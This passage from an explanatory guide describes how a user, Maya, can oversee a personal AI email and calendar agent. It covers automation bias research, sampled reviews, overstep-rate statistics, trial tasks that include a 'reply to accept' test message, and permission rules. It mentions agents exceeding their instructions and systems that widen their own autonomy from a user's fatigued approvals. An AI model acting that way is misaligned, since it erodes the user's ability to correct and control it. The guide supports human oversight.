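Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft and control rooms long before AI agents existed. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments. People become complacent, monitoring an automated system too little, when other work competes for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. The review also covers automation bias, which is relying too heavily on a machine's advice. People may act on wrong advice, or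 fail to act because the machine didn't alert them. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias.

So Maya can't solve the problem by resolving to be more careful. She delegates to the agent because she has other work, and complacency appears when people have other work to do. Doing the review at a fixed time, with nothing else open on the screen, at least removes the competing task.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher because the answers were self-reported. Oversight also appears to be less common on complex tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic's data on agents that use the company's models through its public API. Some form of human oversight accompanied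 87% of those agents' tool calls on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people notice errors that nothing draws attention to. Thirty-six participants completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the supplied checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

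Other tasks contained an obvious failure, which could make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall the participants did no better after an obvious failure than before one. These results are a reason to schedule reviews in advance instead of waiting for a failure to prompt them.

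After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51% on the other three. Practice may explain some of the gain, since there was no comparison group that didn't see its results. Maya could still keep a list of the mistakes she has missed and read it before each review.

#### Siegler's inbox

The technology writer M. G. Siegler (2026) describes a similar change in *Blame My AI Agent*. Muse, Dots and Duet each send him a morning summary of the important messages in his inbox. At first he didn't trust them and kept checking the inbox himself. After a few months he was "okay with giving up the controls", because the agents were good at picking out what mattered.

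He lets the agents do the sorting but not the writing. He rejects every reply they draft because he wants to know what they are saying in his name, and he finds reviewing the drafts tedious.

This is one person's experience, and he gives no count of messages the agents missed. Once he stopped checking the inbox, he lost the easiest way to find out. He jokes about a new excuse, "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me", which describes an error people make when they wait for a machine to alert them. An activity record wouldn't show a missed message, because the agent took no action, so Maya has to look at the mail itself to find one.

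### A review routine

| When | What Maya checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every working day | Sent mail, new invitations, orders and card alerts | 2 minutes |
| Every week | 20 random entries from the rest of the record, and 10 random incoming messages | 15 minutes |
| Every month | Connected apps, rules and standing approvals, memories, scheduled tasks | 20 minutes |
| After a change of model or connector | A fixed set of test tasks | About an hour |

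The daily check covers actions that reach other people. She has already approved most of these emails, but the acknowledgements and toner orders go through without an approval request, and an email that bypassed the harness would show up only in Gmail. A correction is most useful before the recipient acts on the mistake, so a weekly check would often come too late.

The weekly check covers what Maya otherwise never sees, such as archived mail, calendar changes and reads. For each entry, she checks whether her instructions covered the action, and she opens the original message instead of relying on the agent's description. The harness or an ordinary program should pick the entries at random, because the agent would be choosing the evidence used to judge it, and Maya would tend to choose recent or interesting entries. The 10 incoming messages come straight from Gmail, so she can spot any that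 the agent should have told her about. A weekly check also leaves about three weeks to recover anything the agent moved to the trash by mistake.

The monthly check is for permissions and settings that are no longer needed. Maya looks at the apps listed in the agent's settings and on her Google account page, and revokes any she hasn't needed that month. She does the same with standing approvals. She reads the saved memories for notes that have turned one decision into a general rule, although a dot doesn't let her view its memories one by one. Scheduled tasks need a separate check because a one-time request can turn into ongoing monitoring of a topic. Tom's Guide suggests telling a dot to ask before doing this, but the task list will show whether it has followed that instruction.

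Without the trials, the routine takes about 25 hours a year, or 40% of the 62 hours that the mixed design saves Maya compared with making every change herself. She could shorten the routine, but she should cut the daily check last because it covers the most serious mistakes.

### What a sample can show

If a share *p* of the agent's actions are oversteps, the chance that a random sample of *n* actions contains at least one is:

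1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Share of oversteps | Chance of at least one in 20 entries | Chance of at least one in 80 entries (four weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 55% |
| 2% | 33% | 80% |
| 5% | 64% | 98% |

A single week's sample will therefore usually miss a problem that affects 2% of actions, but four weeks of samples will usually include it.

If Maya has found nothing wrong, she can also calculate how high the rate could still be. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time, so she solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for *p*. The bound is about 14% for 20 clean actions, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. At 20 entries a week, she reaches 100 after five weeks and 300 after 15.

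These figures assume that she recognises every overstep she looks at. If she recognises only half, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of alerting her to a 2% overstep rate, and 100 apparently clean entries put the upper bound at about 6%. This is a realistic concern, because participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught fewer than half of the hidden defects.

A mixed sample can also miss a problem with one kind of action. Apart from emails, orders and deletions, Maya's agent takes 378 actions a week, and only 21 are calendar changes. A random sample of 20 of these actions will contain about one calendar change, which is very little evidence about whether she can trust the agent with her calendar.

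#### When actions are not independent

The upper bound assumes that each action is a separate test of the agent, but mistakes often come in batches. If the agent archived 100 newsletters by deciding once for each of five senders, it made only five decisions, so the upper bound on the rate of wrong decisions is 45% instead of 3%. A saved note can have the same effect if it leads the agent to repeat one misunderstanding in dozens of later actions.

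Conditions also change. A clean record from October shows how the agent behaved with the model, connectors and clients it had then. It is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the week before a holiday, when three clients want their work early, and weaker evidence of how it will handle a hostile message.

The chances in the table are more robust. As long as Maya draws the entries at random, they hold even if all of the week's oversteps happened in one hour. If she read 20 consecutive entries instead, she would probably miss that hour.

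### A fresh trial after a change

When the provider changes the model or a connector gains new tools, Maya's old record no longer describes her current agent. A provider may do this without asking her, so the monthly check should include the model's name and each connector's list of tools.

For the trial, she keeps about ten tasks with known correct results and runs them in a test mailbox. In one, she asks the agent to suggest what to archive, then checks that nothing has moved. In another, toner costs $82, just above her limit. A third includes a message with the words "reply to accept". She also tests whether an approval request appears when it should and whether the pause control works. She runs each task three times, since an agent that follows its instructions once may still overstep them the next time.

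Passing the trial proves little, although a failure would be informative. Even if all 30 runs were independent and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%. A small test inbox also lacks features that cause trouble in a real one. It is too small to fill the model's context window, which Summer Yue believed was the problem when she moved from her toy inbox to her real one. It has no years-old instructions or saved notes that conflict with today's request, and no acquaintance who puts friendly pressure on the agent. Maya wrote the test messages herself, so they contain only the problems she thought of.

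After a successful trial, she should therefore have the agent ask about more of its actions in her real accounts for a week or two before she restores its earlier freedom.

### Widening one kind of action

Project managers often write to Maya to say that a deadline has moved. Her policy lets the agent add entries to the "Deadlines" calendar but not move them, and she is considering allowing both. Moving entries is a good candidate for a standing permission. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends such permissions for routine tasks with low stakes and high reversibility, and moving an entry in her own calendar affects nobody else directly.

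She first changes the policy so that the harness asks her about each move, and she notes any that are wrong. She uses the rule for when a question is worth asking to decide how long to continue. Each answer takes 15 seconds, or $0.25 of her time. Suppose a wrong date costs her $10 on average, because she usually notices it when she plans her week. Asking is worthwhile as long as more than 2.5% of the moves are wrong. She needs about 120 moves without a mistake to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 2.5%, which takes 12 weeks at two moves per working day.

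If all 120 are correct, she adds this rule:

```
allow   calendar.move_event  if the calendar is "Deadlines"
                             and there are no guests
                             and the new date is within
                                 14 days of the old one
                             and today is before 30 June
ask     calendar.move_event  if the calendar is "Deadlines"
```

The 14-day limit catches some of the worst errors. If a European project manager writes "3/4" for 3 April and the agent reads it as 4 March, the move will probably exceed the limit and the harness will prompt Maya for approval. The permission also has an end date and lapses unless she renews it, so if she forgets about it, the agent will need her approval more often. For the first two weeks, she also checks every move in the record.

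The same record doesn't justify letting the agent send emails to clients. That is a different kind of action, and a mistake would cause a much larger loss. By the earlier calculation, she would need about 1,200 client emails without a mistake.

### When to narrow it again

Maya can narrow the agent's authority on much weaker evidence than she needs to widen it, because going back to approval requests costs her only half a minute a day. She decides on the triggers in advance, while she isn't tempted to make excuses for a convenient assistant:

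- The agent moves a deadline wrongly. One mistake in the first 120 moves raises the upper bound to about 3.9%, which is above her 2.5% limit. After 300 moves, one mistake would leave it at about 1.6%, and she could keep the rule and fix the cause.
- The agent does something she has expressly forbidden, even if it causes no harm.
- The model or the calendar connector changes.
- A new client or a new type of work makes the earlier moves a poor guide.
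- She has skipped two weekly reviews in a row, so she no longer knows how the agent is doing.

Some researchers propose that the agent make such adjustments itself. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that learns from the developer's approvals, rejections and corrections. It checks with the developer less often on work where it has earned trust, and more often on unfamiliar work. In a survey for the project, 21 software engineers said that fixed settings frustrated them and that the amount of oversight they wanted changed over time.

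But an approval may be a sign of fatigue. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, and a third of their respondents admitted they had grown less careful. If Maya accepts 50 requests without reading them, an agent that learns from her clicks will act as if she no longer wants to be asked. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that update their rules from the user's decisions and give the user no way to prevent or reverse the updates. A product could instead suggest the wider rule, show Maya the 120 moves that support it, and leave the existing rule in place until she agrees.
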